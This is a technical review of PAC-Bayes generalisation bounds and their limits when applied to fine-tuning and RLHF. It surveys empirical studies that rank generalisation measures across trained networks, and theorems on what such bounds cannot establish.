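Suppose the reference model answers yes or no with equal probability, and coin flips determine the correct answers to 1,000 training prompts. The trained model memorises these answers and behaves like the reference on all other prompts. Its output divergence on each training prompt is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Putting 0.69 into the kl form with δ = 0.05 gives an error bound of 0.8%, although the model is wrong half the time on new prompts. The correct divergence is 693 nats, because training selects one of 2^1,000 possible sets of answers. This gives a bound of 50.4%, which is correctly vacuous.

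*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes a valid connection between output divergence and PAC-Bayes divergence. It treats a policy as an average over many predictors drawn from Q, so the probability of a response is the share of predictors that choose it. The logging policy, which collected the data, is the same kind of average over predictors drawn from the prior P. By the data-processing inequality, the output divergence between the two policies on any prompt is at most the PAC-Bayes divergence, KL(Q‖P). A large output divergence therefore implies a large PAC-Bayes divergence, but the PAC-Bayes divergence can also be large when the output divergence is small, as in the coin-flip example, where the output divergence is 0.69 nats and the PAC-Bayes divergence is 693 nats.

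*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* correctly defines its prior and posterior as distributions over policies. But its posterior is "induced by" a single set of fine-tuned weights, so the theorem needs a rule for turning those weights into a distribution. If the rule were the usual one of adding Gaussian noise to the weights, the divergence would measure changes in weights as well as in behaviour.

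Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, keep the two quantities separate. Their theorem covers a policy drawn from Q and tested on n prompts with K responses each. Because a few responses can have extreme log-probability ratios between the trained and reference models, implementations often clip these ratios to lie between −τ and τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the sampling error is then at most

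(1 + 2βτ)(1 + 1/√K) √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ)] / 2n)

The PAC-Bayes divergence appears under the square root, while the RLHF penalty affects only the range of the objective. If β is 0.1 and τ is 10, the penalty triples both the range and the bound on the sampling error.

The full bound adds two terms that do not shrink as the number of test prompts grows, one for the bias that clipping causes and one for errors in the reward model. The reward term multiplies the reward model's typical error on its own training distribution by a coefficient that measures how far the trained policy has moved from that distribution. Tang and colleagues assume that this coefficient is finite, that the reward model's squared error is bounded, and that the log-probability ratios have a finite average size. They also require the prior to be independent of the test prompts and responses. They note that developers usually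 cannot observe the reward model's true error from preference comparisons, so the theorem helps explain where errors come from but does not readily give a certificate.

A small RLHF penalty does not guarantee a small coefficient either. Suppose the reward model is trained on responses from the reference model. The reference model gives one type of response with probability one in a million, and the trained policy gives it with probability 1%. If the relative probabilities are otherwise the same, the output divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the coefficient is about 10. A typical reward error of 0.05 could then become an error of 0.5 in the average reward.

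The PAC-Bayes divergence can also be small when the penalty is large. Choosing one of 100 checkpoints fixed before the test gives a divergence of only 4.6 nats, however much the checkpoints' responses differ from the reference model's.

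## Whether the measured divergence tracks generalisation across trained networks

Ordinary training rarely rescales a network as drastically as in the examples above, so the divergence could still track generalisation among networks trained in practice. To find out, researchers train many networks, compute a measure for each, and check whether networks with larger values have larger generalisation gaps.

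A measure can track generalisation across networks without giving a tight bound. Suppose three networks have generalisation gaps of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Bounds of 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 would be vacuous but rank the networks correctly, while bounds of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07 would be much tighter but reverse the order. Most comparisons therefore use the divergence, or a formula based on it, as a score for ranking networks rather than as a guarantee.

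### From random labels to thousands of networks

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) argues that low sharpness, meaning that the training loss rises little when the weights change slightly, does not ensure generalisation by itself. The paper uses PAC-Bayes to combine sharpness with the length of the weight vector. With a prior centred on zero and equal noise in P and Q, the divergence increases with the length of the weight vector and decreases as the network tolerates more noise.

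*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) tests this combination on VGG, a convolutional image classifier, trained on subsets of CIFAR10 with true or random labels. At the same sharpness, for example a rise of 0.05 in the loss, the networks trained on random labels had higher norms. The evidence is mainly plots, but it shows why noise tolerance matters, since length alone did not distinguish the two networks that Casado and colleagues trained.

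Random labels are an easy test, though, because the two groups of networks differ so much. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, 2019) warned that artificial changes to the data can lead to conclusions that do not hold for typical networks. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on the true CIFAR10 labels, one for every combination of three options for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Including repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at roughly the same training loss, because differences in training loss could otherwise have predicted the generalisation gap.

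To score more than 40 measures, they used Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A pair is in the right order if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking −1 and a random one about 0.

The plain score can be misleadingly high. Jiang and colleagues describe a measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and guesses when two have the same depth. It would have scored 0.362 on their data. They therefore also computed a controlled score by comparing only networks that differed in a single setting, then averaging the scores over the seven settings. The depth measure gets 0.11 on this controlled score.

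| Measure | Controlled score | Plain score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.516 | 0.484 |
| True gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.487 | 0.714 |
| PAC-Bayes, prior centred on zero | 0.360 | 0.293 |
| Noise tolerance alone (1/σ) | 0.346 | 0.303 |
| PAC-Bayes, prior centred on the initial weights | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.052 | 0.073 |
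| Number of weights | −0.154 | −0.175 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.341 | −0.263 |

Here σ is the largest noise at which the network's training error stays within 10%. The basic PAC-Bayes measure, with its prior centred on zero, scored 0.360, which corresponds to the right order in 68% of comparisons. This score is better than it looks, because many of the networks had similar gaps and even the true gap with a little added noise scored only 0.487. The measure did well when the learning rate changed (0.705), but did slightly worse than chance when dropout (−0.076) or width (−0.086) changed.

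Almost all of its success came from noise tolerance, since leaving out the length of the weights lowered the score only to 0.346. The version centred on the initial weights, which is closer to the usual set-up for fine-tuning, scored 0.066. On SVHN the two versions scored 0.319 and 0.050.

Distance from the initial weights was a misleading measure of complexity, because networks that had moved further tended to generalise better. Stronger dropout, for example, usually reduces the generalisation gap, and here it went with larger distances. The correlation between distance and the gap remained negative among the networks trained without weight decay. However, these networks started from random weights, so they had to move to learn anything. A pre-trained model already has useful features, so a large distance could mean something different.

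### Average scores and worst cases

An average can hide settings in which a measure is always wrong. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst failure among the cases it is meant to cover. The study compared pairs of configurations that differed only in learning rate, depth, width, amount of training data or dataset. Ten random seeds for each configuration gave 100 comparisons per pair, and 1.6 million comparisons in total using 24 measures.

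For every measure, there was at least one pair of configurations where it predicted the wrong direction in every comparison. In the worst case, none did better than chance. One bad pair is enough to produce this result, so it does not show that the measures usually fail. Dziugaite and colleagues also found that some PAC-Bayes measures were reliable across many of the pairs that differed in depth or width. One of these measures worked well when depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it rose from 4 to 5. Almost all of its failures with depth were on CIFAR10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

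Part of the difference from the 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues comes from random variation. Of 4,000 pairs of networks that differed in width, only 328 had generalisation gaps that differed by more than the noise between training runs. The 2019 study did not filter out such noise, so its low scores for width may be weak evidence about the measures. The choice of networks also matters. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout, but none of the 2020 networks did. For changes in depth on CIFAR10, the basic PAC-Bayes measure scored 0.546 in the 2019 study, whereas no measure in the 2020 study did much better than chance on average.

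Most measures correctly predicted a smaller gap with more training data, but a bound of the form √(c/n) falls as n grows only if c grows more slowly than n. In some shallow, narrow networks, certain norm-based bounds rose with the amount of data while the true gap fell. The same could happen in fine-tuning, because more data often means more training steps and a larger displacement.

### Stress tests on datasets and training settings

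The 2019 and 2020 studies mainly asked whether a measure moves in the right direction. In October 2025 Zhang and Louis also examined how much it moves, and whether it reflects the difficulty of the task. Their standard PAC-Bayes measure was

√([‖w‖²/4σ² + ln(n/δ) + 10] / n)

where w is the list of weights and σ the noise level. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on growing samples from MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10. The test error was lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR10, and it fell fastest on MNIST. The PAC-Bayes measure was nearly the same for all three datasets at each sample size, with either of two optimisers. Since the formula divides by n, the measure can fall as data accumulates without reflecting how well the network learns a particular task.

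Corrupting the labels had an inconsistent effect on the measure. With 10,000 training examples, a learning rate of 0.01 and the Adam optimiser, the measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 as the share of wrong labels increased. At a learning rate of 0.001, it stayed around 8 and followed a shallow U shape. With stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, it stayed between 12 and 13. The choice of optimiser therefore affected the measure much more than label corruption did.

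After ResNet-50 had fitted all its FashionMNIST training examples, the PAC-Bayes measures kept rising slowly under Adam but stayed flat under stochastic gradient descent. The generalisation error changed little in either case.

Zhang and Louis quantified this instability by comparing networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. They trained three architectures on two datasets, with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. The PAC-Bayes measure typically differed between networks matched in this way by a factor of 1.7 when centred on zero and 2.6 when centred on the initial weights. Distance from the initial weights differed by a factor of 4.1, and PAC-Bayes versions that scale the noise to the size of each weight differed by a factor of only about 1.1. Stability alone does not make a measure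 a good predictor, since the number of weights is perfectly stable on this test but predicts the gap poorly.

#### Compression bounds

Zhang and Louis also recomputed the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR10 with different amounts of data. The divergence, which is essentially the length of the compressed file, stayed almost flat as the sample grew. The rounded network's training error was large and rose until it was close to its test error. They conclude that this training error, rather than the divergence, mainly determines the value of the bound, so the bound largely measures the quality of the compression.

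The divergence is flat partly because each curve used a fixed number of trainable parameters, such as 3,500 or 10,000, which largely determines the length of the file. If an analyst chose the best number for each sample size, the divergence might grow with the data. The objection about training error is stronger, because the original network often makes almost no training mistakes and so behaves very differently from the network that the bound covers.

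#### The function-space bound

The bound based on the probability that a random network fits the data did better than the PAC-Bayes measure. It ranked the three datasets correctly, reflected how quickly the error fell on each, and rose steadily as more labels were wrong. Zhang and Louis computed it on two-class versions of the datasets, so the comparison with the ten-class PAC-Bayes measure is not exact.

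The bound was also tested by rearranging the pixels of MNIST images. A fully connected network's design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so applying the same new order to every image does not make the task harder. The test error stayed near 3% and the bound at 14.2%. Giving each image its own random order, which destroys the useful signal, raised the error to 49–50% and the bound to 53.2%. For ResNet-50, which relies on neighbouring pixels, a single new order raised the error from 1.4–2.5% to 4.1–6.0% and the bound from 10.1% to 17.0%.

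One objection Zhang and Louis address is that optimisers affect generalisation, so a good measure should react to them. They agree that it should react when the predictions change, but object to large swings when the predictions and test error barely change. Another objection is that better measures already correct for the scale of the weights or use a reference point, such as the initial weights. They welcome these improvements but report that the improved measures' trends can still reverse after small changes to training.

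Critics could also say that the function-space bound is stable only because it ignores how a network is trained. Zhang and Louis therefore use it as a benchmark for other measures. This omission is serious for adaptation. If two developers fine-tune the same base model on the same data with different learning rates, the bound gives both models the same value, even if one generalises much better.

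### Sharpness and complexity as two numbers

A PAC-Bayes formula combines noise tolerance and distance into one number, which may lose information. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two separate. It predicts that a network that is both less sharp and less complex than another should have the smaller generalisation gap, and makes no prediction when one network is sharper and the other more complex. The contradiction rate is the share of predictions that are wrong, so guessing would give about 50%.

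The study tried four measures of sharpness with four of complexity, on networks that had all reached a training loss of 0.01 or less. One complexity measure was the length of the weight vector. Another, the function norm, uses only the network's outputs. For each image in a fixed reference set, it subtracts the average class score from the score for each class. The norm is the length of the vector of all these centred scores, so two networks that compute the same function have the same norm. Under some simplifying Gaussian assumptions, its square is proportional to a divergence between distributions over functions.

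Cheng and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to predict the gap from sharpness and complexity. R² is the share of the gap's variation that the regression accounts for. The table shows results for one measure of sharpness, the average rise in loss when random noise changes each weight by about half its size.

| Networks | Function norm: contradictions | R² | Weight length: contradictions | R² |
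|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 1.5% | 0.95 | 3.0% | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR10 | 1.5% | 0.85 | 3.4% | 0.68 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR100 | 9.4% | 0.82 | 7.0% | 0.78 |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR100 | 31.3% | 0.32 | 40.0% | 0.01 |
| Four CIFAR10 architectures together | 2.1% | 0.88 | 29.9% | 0.17 |
| Six architectures, both datasets | 2.7% | 0.87 | 30.7% | 0.04 |

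The length of the weights tracked generalisation well within many individual architectures, particularly with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay. It mostly failed to do so when Cheng and colleagues pooled different architectures, whereas the function norm kept its low contradiction rate. This is consistent with the argument that complexity should depend on the function and not on how the weights represent it.

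The amount of noise used to measure sharpness also mattered. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, combining the length of the weights with curvature, which describes very small changes to them, gave a contradiction rate of 49.5%, compared with 3.4% using the larger noise. A PAC-Bayes bound uses the training error at the noise level of Q, so this result favours measuring that error directly over estimating it from curvature.

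These results are much more encouraging than the 2019 score of 0.360, but the two are not directly comparable. The 2019 networks differed in width and dropout, where the PAC-Bayes measure did worst, while Cheng and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum within each architecture.

The contradiction rate also leaves out the harder comparisons. Suppose two measures each order 80% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of pairs, and only 6% of those are wrong. Combining them is informative, but it leaves the other 32% unordered. The regression covers every network, so it is a fairer test of the second factor. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, adding sharpness to the function norm raised R² from 0.72 to 0.85.

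This study also measures the gap as a difference in loss rather than in error rate. Doubling all of a network's scores would leave its predictions unchanged, but it would double the function norm and make confident mistakes add more to the test loss. The function norm may therefore track the gap partly because it reflects overconfidence.

No pair of measures worked well for WideResNet without batch normalisation. The lowest contradiction rate for any pair was 27.7%, barely better than the 29.1% for the function norm alone. Cheng and colleagues do not know whether this case needs better measures of the same two factors or an additional factor.

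### Distance from a pre-trained model

None of these comparisons measured distance from a pre-trained checkpoint. Zhang and Louis mention that distance from the pre-trained weights has some theoretical and empirical support as a measure, but their own tests use distance from the initial weights of networks trained on image datasets. We cannot infer from those results, or from the negative correlation found in 2019, whether distance from the pre-trained weights predicts the generalisation gap after fine-tuning.

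For language models, the evidence is mostly indirect. Song and colleagues measured the loss and its gradients but did not compare divergences with generalisation gaps. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, the judges with very small adapters had higher test errors than those with ordinary LoRA, but the small-adapter judges could still have had smaller generalisation gaps.

The hate-speech experiment is a more direct comparison, although it involves prompts instead of weights. The gap was 5.4 percentage points for the prompt with the larger divergence and −1.9 points for the other. A complexity measure should give this order, but two prompts and 160 training examples are far too few to establish a pattern.

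A proper test would fine-tune many copies of one base model on the same dataset and change one training setting at a time. Each run would have to stop at the same training loss, because longer runs would probably have both larger displacements and larger generalisation gaps, and the displacement might then only reflect the length of training. The test would also need to vary the amount of data, because more data could increase the displacement while reducing the gap. Noise tolerance would have to be a separate variable, since it accounted for most of the PAC-Bayes measure's success in 2019.

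#### A useful penalty can be a poor measure

Limiting the distance from the base weights could improve fine-tuning even if that distance does not predict the generalisation gap. Cheng and colleagues make this distinction for weight decay, which penalises the squared length of the weights. Weight decay often improves test performance, although rescaling the weights can change their length without changing the function the network computes. A good penalty may be useless for comparing networks, though a measure that predicts generalisation across many networks will probably also work well as a penalty.

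Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with support vector machines. An SVM uses the shortest weight vector that separates the training examples with a fixed margin, and a bound on its error grows with the length of that vector. Multiplying the weights by ten after training would make the bound ten times larger without changing any predictions, so the length is informative only because of how the training rule and the data produced it.

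Experiments that add a measure to the training objective as a penalty are also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that the penalty can make optimisation harder, so a poor result may not be evidence against the measure. The penalty may also have no visible effect because the optimiser already keeps the measure low.

The results for pre-trained language models do not isolate the effect of distance either. PAC-tuning combines its penalty with learned noise, and the usual penalty in RLHF applies to outputs, not weights. Song and colleagues' Sparse Increment Fine-Tuning, which updates only the weights with large gradients, performed competitively on GLUE and instruction tuning. But it limits only the number of weights that change, and those weights can still move far.

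## Theorems on what PAC-Bayes bounds cannot do

The divergence's mixed record in these experiments might improve with a better prior, different noise or a tighter inequality. But learning theorists have proved limits that these changes cannot remove. Each limit depends on assumptions about the task, the learning algorithm or the type of bound, and fine-tuning may or may not satisfy them.

### An easy task with an arbitrarily large divergence

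Suppose each input is a whole number from 1 to N, labeled negative up to some unknown threshold and positive above it. An algorithm can learn this task by returning any threshold that fits all the examples. Its error can exceed 5% only if no example falls in the 5% of inputs just below the true threshold, or none falls in the 5% just above it. With 100 examples, the probability of this is at most 2 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 1.2%, however large N is.

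Livni and Moran proved in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) that PAC-Bayes cannot establish this result. For any sample size, learning algorithm and number of nats, if N is large enough, there is a data distribution for which, with probability at least 1/16, either the divergence exceeds that number or the error exceeds 25%. This is true for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution.

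Suppose an algorithm always returns the largest negative example as its threshold, all N inputs are equally likely, and the true threshold is in the middle. With 100 examples, the returned threshold is too low by N/100 on average, so the error is about 1%. But the threshold's position varies over a range of about that size, and the prior has to spread its probability over that range. Even with the best prior, the average divergence is about ln(N/100) + 1 nats. For N = 10⁹ this is 17 nats, and the kl form with δ = 0.05 guarantees an error below 21%. For N = 10³⁰ it is 65 nats, and the bound is 51%, which is vacuous.

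The algorithm could instead spread Q evenly over all the thresholds that fit the examples. Under a uniform prior, the divergence is then only about 4 nats for any large N. But under a different data distribution, where the inputs are all powers of two, the divergence again grows without limit, though only about as fast as ln ln N. More than half of the fitting thresholds then lie between the smallest positive example and the next lower power of two, so where Q concentrates depends on which powers are in the sample.

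Livni and Moran find such a distribution for any algorithm using Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. It guarantees a large set of inputs on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the examples and their labels, not on the examples' actual values. The hard distribution is uniform over this set. If the algorithm learns the task, its probability of a positive prediction must rise from near 0 to near 1 as the input increases, so it must jump noticeably at some example. Moving that example between its neighbours also moves the jump. Each of the many possible positions gives a different posterior, and no single prior can be close to most of these posteriors.

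The limitation requires the input distribution to be chosen after the algorithm. If a developer knows the distribution in advance and spaces 100 thresholds evenly by probability, one of them will disagree with the true threshold on only about 1% of inputs. A uniform prior over these thresholds keeps the divergence to at most 4.6 nats.

Livni and Moran consider the weak dependence on N perhaps the biggest caveat to their theorem. The theorem implies that the sample size needed for a useful PAC-Bayes bound grows at least as fast as log\* N, the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to reach 1. With base-2 logarithms, log\* N is only 5 for an N with nearly 20,000 digits.

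### Letting the prior see a second sample

The threshold problem disappears if the prior can use more information. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) pairs each training example with a hypothetical "ghost" example from the same source. The prior may depend on all the pairs, but not on which member of each pair the algorithm trained on.

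One hundred pairs contain 200 numbers, and an algorithm that returns the largest negative example must return one of them, or a default value if its training sample has no negative examples. A uniform prior over these 201 possible outputs gives a divergence of 5.3 nats, whether N is 10⁹ or 10³⁰. More generally, for a class of VC dimension d, a suitable algorithm that minimises training error has a divergence of at most d ln(2n) nats.

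The constants in the theorem are large, so for thresholds its bound on the average error falls below 50% only with more than 1,100 examples. But the complexity term can shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n even when some labels are randomly wrong, which standard PAC-Bayes bounds do not achieve.

With the best possible prior, the average divergence equals the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the trained model contains about which member of each pair was in the training set. Because n pairs allow only 2ⁿ training sets, this quantity is at most n ln 2 nats, so it is finite even for a single network without noise.

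This reply preserves a form of PAC-Bayes, but it does not justify interpreting distance from the base weights as capacity. The new prior changes with the sample, so it is no longer a fixed distribution around a checkpoint. Computing the conditional mutual information exactly for a fine-tuned language model could also require fine-tuning on each of the 2ⁿ possible training sets.

### When uniform convergence fails for good models

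Classical capacity bounds rely on uniform convergence, meaning that the population and empirical risks are close for every model in a set at once. After the random-label experiments, theorists tried to get better bounds by restricting the set to models that training finds. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) showed that even this restricted approach can fail.

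In experiments on networks trained on MNIST with a batch size of one, ten times as much data reduced the test error by a factor of about 2.7. But the weights ended up farther from their initial values, and two published bounds that depend on the weights, one of them derived by a PAC-Bayes argument, became nearly five times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Their theorem uses a linear classifier. Each input contains a few signal coordinates, which determine its class, and D noise coordinates, which carry no information about it. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step. Suppose there are 1,000 times as many noise coordinates as training examples. The table shows how each part of the input contributes to the score, where a positive total means a correct prediction.

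| Inputs | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New examples | 4 | usually between −2 and 2 | usually between 2 and 6 |
| Training examples with the noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier makes no training errors and gets about 4 in 100,000 new examples wrong, but it misclassifies every training example when the example's noise is reversed. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed sample was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

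A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small fraction δ of samples, but these must be the same samples for every classifier. Each trained classifier has its own bad sample, on which its empirical risk is 1 even though its population risk is near 0. Together, these bad samples make up more than a fraction δ of all samples, so the bound must hold on at least one of them. Any two-sided uniform convergence bound must therefore be close to 1, even if it covers only the accurate classifiers that training finds.

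Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to classify points in 1,000 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even with about 65,000 training examples, although its error on random test points kept falling as the training set grew. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny fluctuations around the training data.

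#### Which PAC-Bayes bounds the theorem covers

PAC-Bayes bounds usually limit only how far the randomised predictor's true risk can exceed its training risk, but the kl form also limits how far it can fall below. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that two common ways of extending such a bound to a single network have the same problem. One adds to the bound the absolute changes in loss that the noise causes on the training data and on new data. In the linear example, the resulting bound cannot fall much below 0.22, even with the best prior and posterior. The other uses margins, and its bound is close to 1. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect, but do not prove, that every such extension has this problem.

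The theorem does not cover bounds on the randomised predictor or on a compressed network. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves an accurate classifier with few parameters and a useful bound, but no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter do not rule out that such arguments could succeed for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

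#### Forgetting a few bits

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still explain part of the gap. They compare the trained model h with a surrogate Q that depends less on the training data:

R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(h)]

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle bracket. In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether at most half the bits are ones. The learner makes mistakes only on mirror images of its training inputs, in which every bit is flipped. If the strings have 1,000 bits, new data will almost never contain one of these mirror images. But the mirrored inputs, with their correct labels, are as likely a sample as the original, and the learner gets them wrong, so uniform convergence fails.

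The surrogate discards the first few bits of each training input and replaces them with new random bits for every prediction. If it discards 24 bits, it gets a given mirror image wrong about once in 17 million predictions. It has the same average population risk as the original learner. With 1,000 training examples, the resulting bound on the original learner's average gap is about 0.3%.

A PAC-Bayes posterior can play the same role. If Q is a noisy posterior and h is the network at its centre, the first and last brackets add up to the penalty that Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound for smooth losses. This penalty is a signed difference, so the theorem about absolute changes does not directly apply.

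A useful surrogate is hard to find without knowing how the data were generated. In their second example, linear regression, Negrea and colleagues train the surrogate on noiseless labels, which a developer would not normally have. The surrogate's training error also remains well above the original model's, so the rest of the gap needs a separate explanation. A surrogate independent of the training data does not help either, because the decomposition then just restates the original gap.

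### What the weights and the sample cannot reveal

A more general limit applies to any formula that estimates population risk from the trained model and its training sample. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no such formula can be uniformly tight, meaning accurate for every algorithm and every data distribution, if the VC dimension of the model class is at least twice the number of training examples. The estimate is then off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that the paper considers.

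For example, suppose a class of models can label 1,000 images in every possible way, and two developers have the same 500 of them, with the same labels, as training data. The first developer always returns the same model, whatever the data, and it happens to label all 1,000 images correctly. The second picks at random among the models that fit the training data and happens to pick the same model, but in this case the labels of the other 500 images are unrelated to those of the training images. The model is then wrong about roughly 250 of the 1,000 images, or 25%. The formula takes the same model and sample as inputs in both cases, so it must give the same error estimate, which is off by at least about 12.5 points in at least one of them.

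The Gaussian divergence from a fixed checkpoint is part of such a formula if a fixed rule determines the noise. A better choice of noise or a correction for symmetries in the weights could improve the formula for particular tasks, but could not make it accurate for all of them. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem also covers PAC-Bayes measures of flatness and some compression bounds, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. The theorem does not cover held-out bounds because they use additional data.

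Knowing the training algorithm helps, but it does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the error. Parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones in a chosen set of bits is odd, provide an example. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs. With fewer examples than bits, several parity functions can fit the sample, so a learner needs some preference among them. The learner can succeed if it prefers the true function, but the same sample can also come from a function it does not prefer. It may then return the same answer as before and be wrong on half of all inputs. For learners with a certain kind of preference, every estimate of the error is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 14%, even if the formula includes a full description of the algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that if an algorithm performs well in such settings, we cannot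 be certain that it does.

PAC-Bayes bounds remain valid despite this limit, because a bound can hold in every case while overestimating the error in some. A bound can also be tight for a particular model, which an analyst can check by computing it. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating, for each new bound, the data distributions or algorithms for which it is tight. In fine-tuning, centering the prior on a pre-trained checkpoint partly does this, since the bound can be tight only if good models for the new task lie close enough to that checkpoint.

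### How much weight to give the divergence when labels are noisy

Developers can also use the divergence as a penalty during training, and must then decide how strong to make it. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, analyse a rule that chooses Q to minimise

n H(R̂(Q)) + λ KL(Q‖P)

while keeping the training error at or below 50%. Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and the divergence is in bits. The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to list the training labels that Q gets wrong. In this rule λ multiplies the divergence, whereas in Catoni's linear form it divides it, so a larger λ now keeps Q closer to P.

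Setting λ to 1 can lead to overfitting, however much data there is. The choice looks natural because the rule then minimises a total description length. It also matches an empirical Bayes procedure, which estimates the rate of label noise from the data and then applies Bayes' rule. The table gives the worst-case error in the limit of unlimited data when the prior gives reasonable weight to a predictor with an error of 10%. The values follow from the formulas in the paper.

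| λ | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 27.8% |
| 2 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 11.0% |

The proof uses one good predictor and an infinite list of worse ones. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, the good predictor has an error of 10%, and the others have an error of 27%. Listing the good predictor's mistakes takes about 469 bits. Among roughly 2⁴⁵⁴ of the worse predictors, one will probably fit every training label by chance, and identifying it takes about 454 bits. With λ = 1, the rule therefore selects this worse predictor over the good one.

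A PAC-Bayes certificate would reveal the mistake. If the prior gives the good predictor probability 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the kl form bounds its error by 14.6%, compared with 27.5% for the lucky predictor. The inequality is sound, but adding up the bits gives the divergence too little weight.

To approach the best achievable error, λ has to grow without limit as the sample grows, but more slowly than n/log n. The best choice is roughly

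λ = √(n / (KL(Q\*‖P) + log₂ n))

where Q\* is the good predictor that the rule competes with. For 10,000 examples and a divergence of 10 bits, this is about 21. If λ grows faster than n, Q stays close to the prior and the rule underfits, with a worst-case error that approaches 50%.

A fixed prior on the noise rate does not solve the problem, because its effect disappears as the amount of data grows. The prior would have to change with the sample size, which is not standard Bayesian practice. The examples of overfitting also apply to the full Bayesian posterior, but Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro do not know whether a growing λ makes that posterior reach the best error. If some predictor with a finite divergence makes no mistakes, any fixed λ is enough in the original rule.

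### Which of these limits apply to fine-tuning

The result on formulas that use only the weights and the sample applies most directly to full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA. It requires a model class that can label some set of inputs, at least twice the size of the sample, in every possible way. The large parameter counts of both methods are evidence that they meet this condition, but not proof.

Very small adapters do not meet this condition. The 80-bit safety judges described earlier can take at most 2⁸⁰ forms, so their VC dimension is at most 80, far below the number of examples in BeaverTails. With that many examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that every judge's population error is within one percentage point of its empirical error. The failure of uniform convergence that Nagarajan and Kolter constructed therefore cannot occur for these judges.

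The question is open for larger adapters. The ReLU experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the failure, but the network started from random weights and the data were artificial. Fine-tuning might create similar fluctuations around its training examples, or the pre-trained features might prevent them. One could test this by looking for a sample that is as likely as the training data but makes the fine-tuned model fail, although natural text has no obvious symmetry that could be used to construct one.

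The threshold theorem is an existence proof with little direct bearing on practice. Its data distribution is designed to defeat a particular algorithm, and its general argument requires an extremely large range of inputs. The theorem shows that PAC-Bayes bounds cannot explain everything that is learnable, but a particular fine-tuning task may still have a good bound.

The analysis of noisy labels is more useful in practice, because fine-tuning data often contain mistakes and disagreements. A developer who penalises the divergence should not assume that the Bayesian weight of 1 is safe. But the theorem describes the worst case for a specific rule with two classes, so it does not predict how much a real model would overfit at that weight. Held-out data can help the developer choose a better weight.
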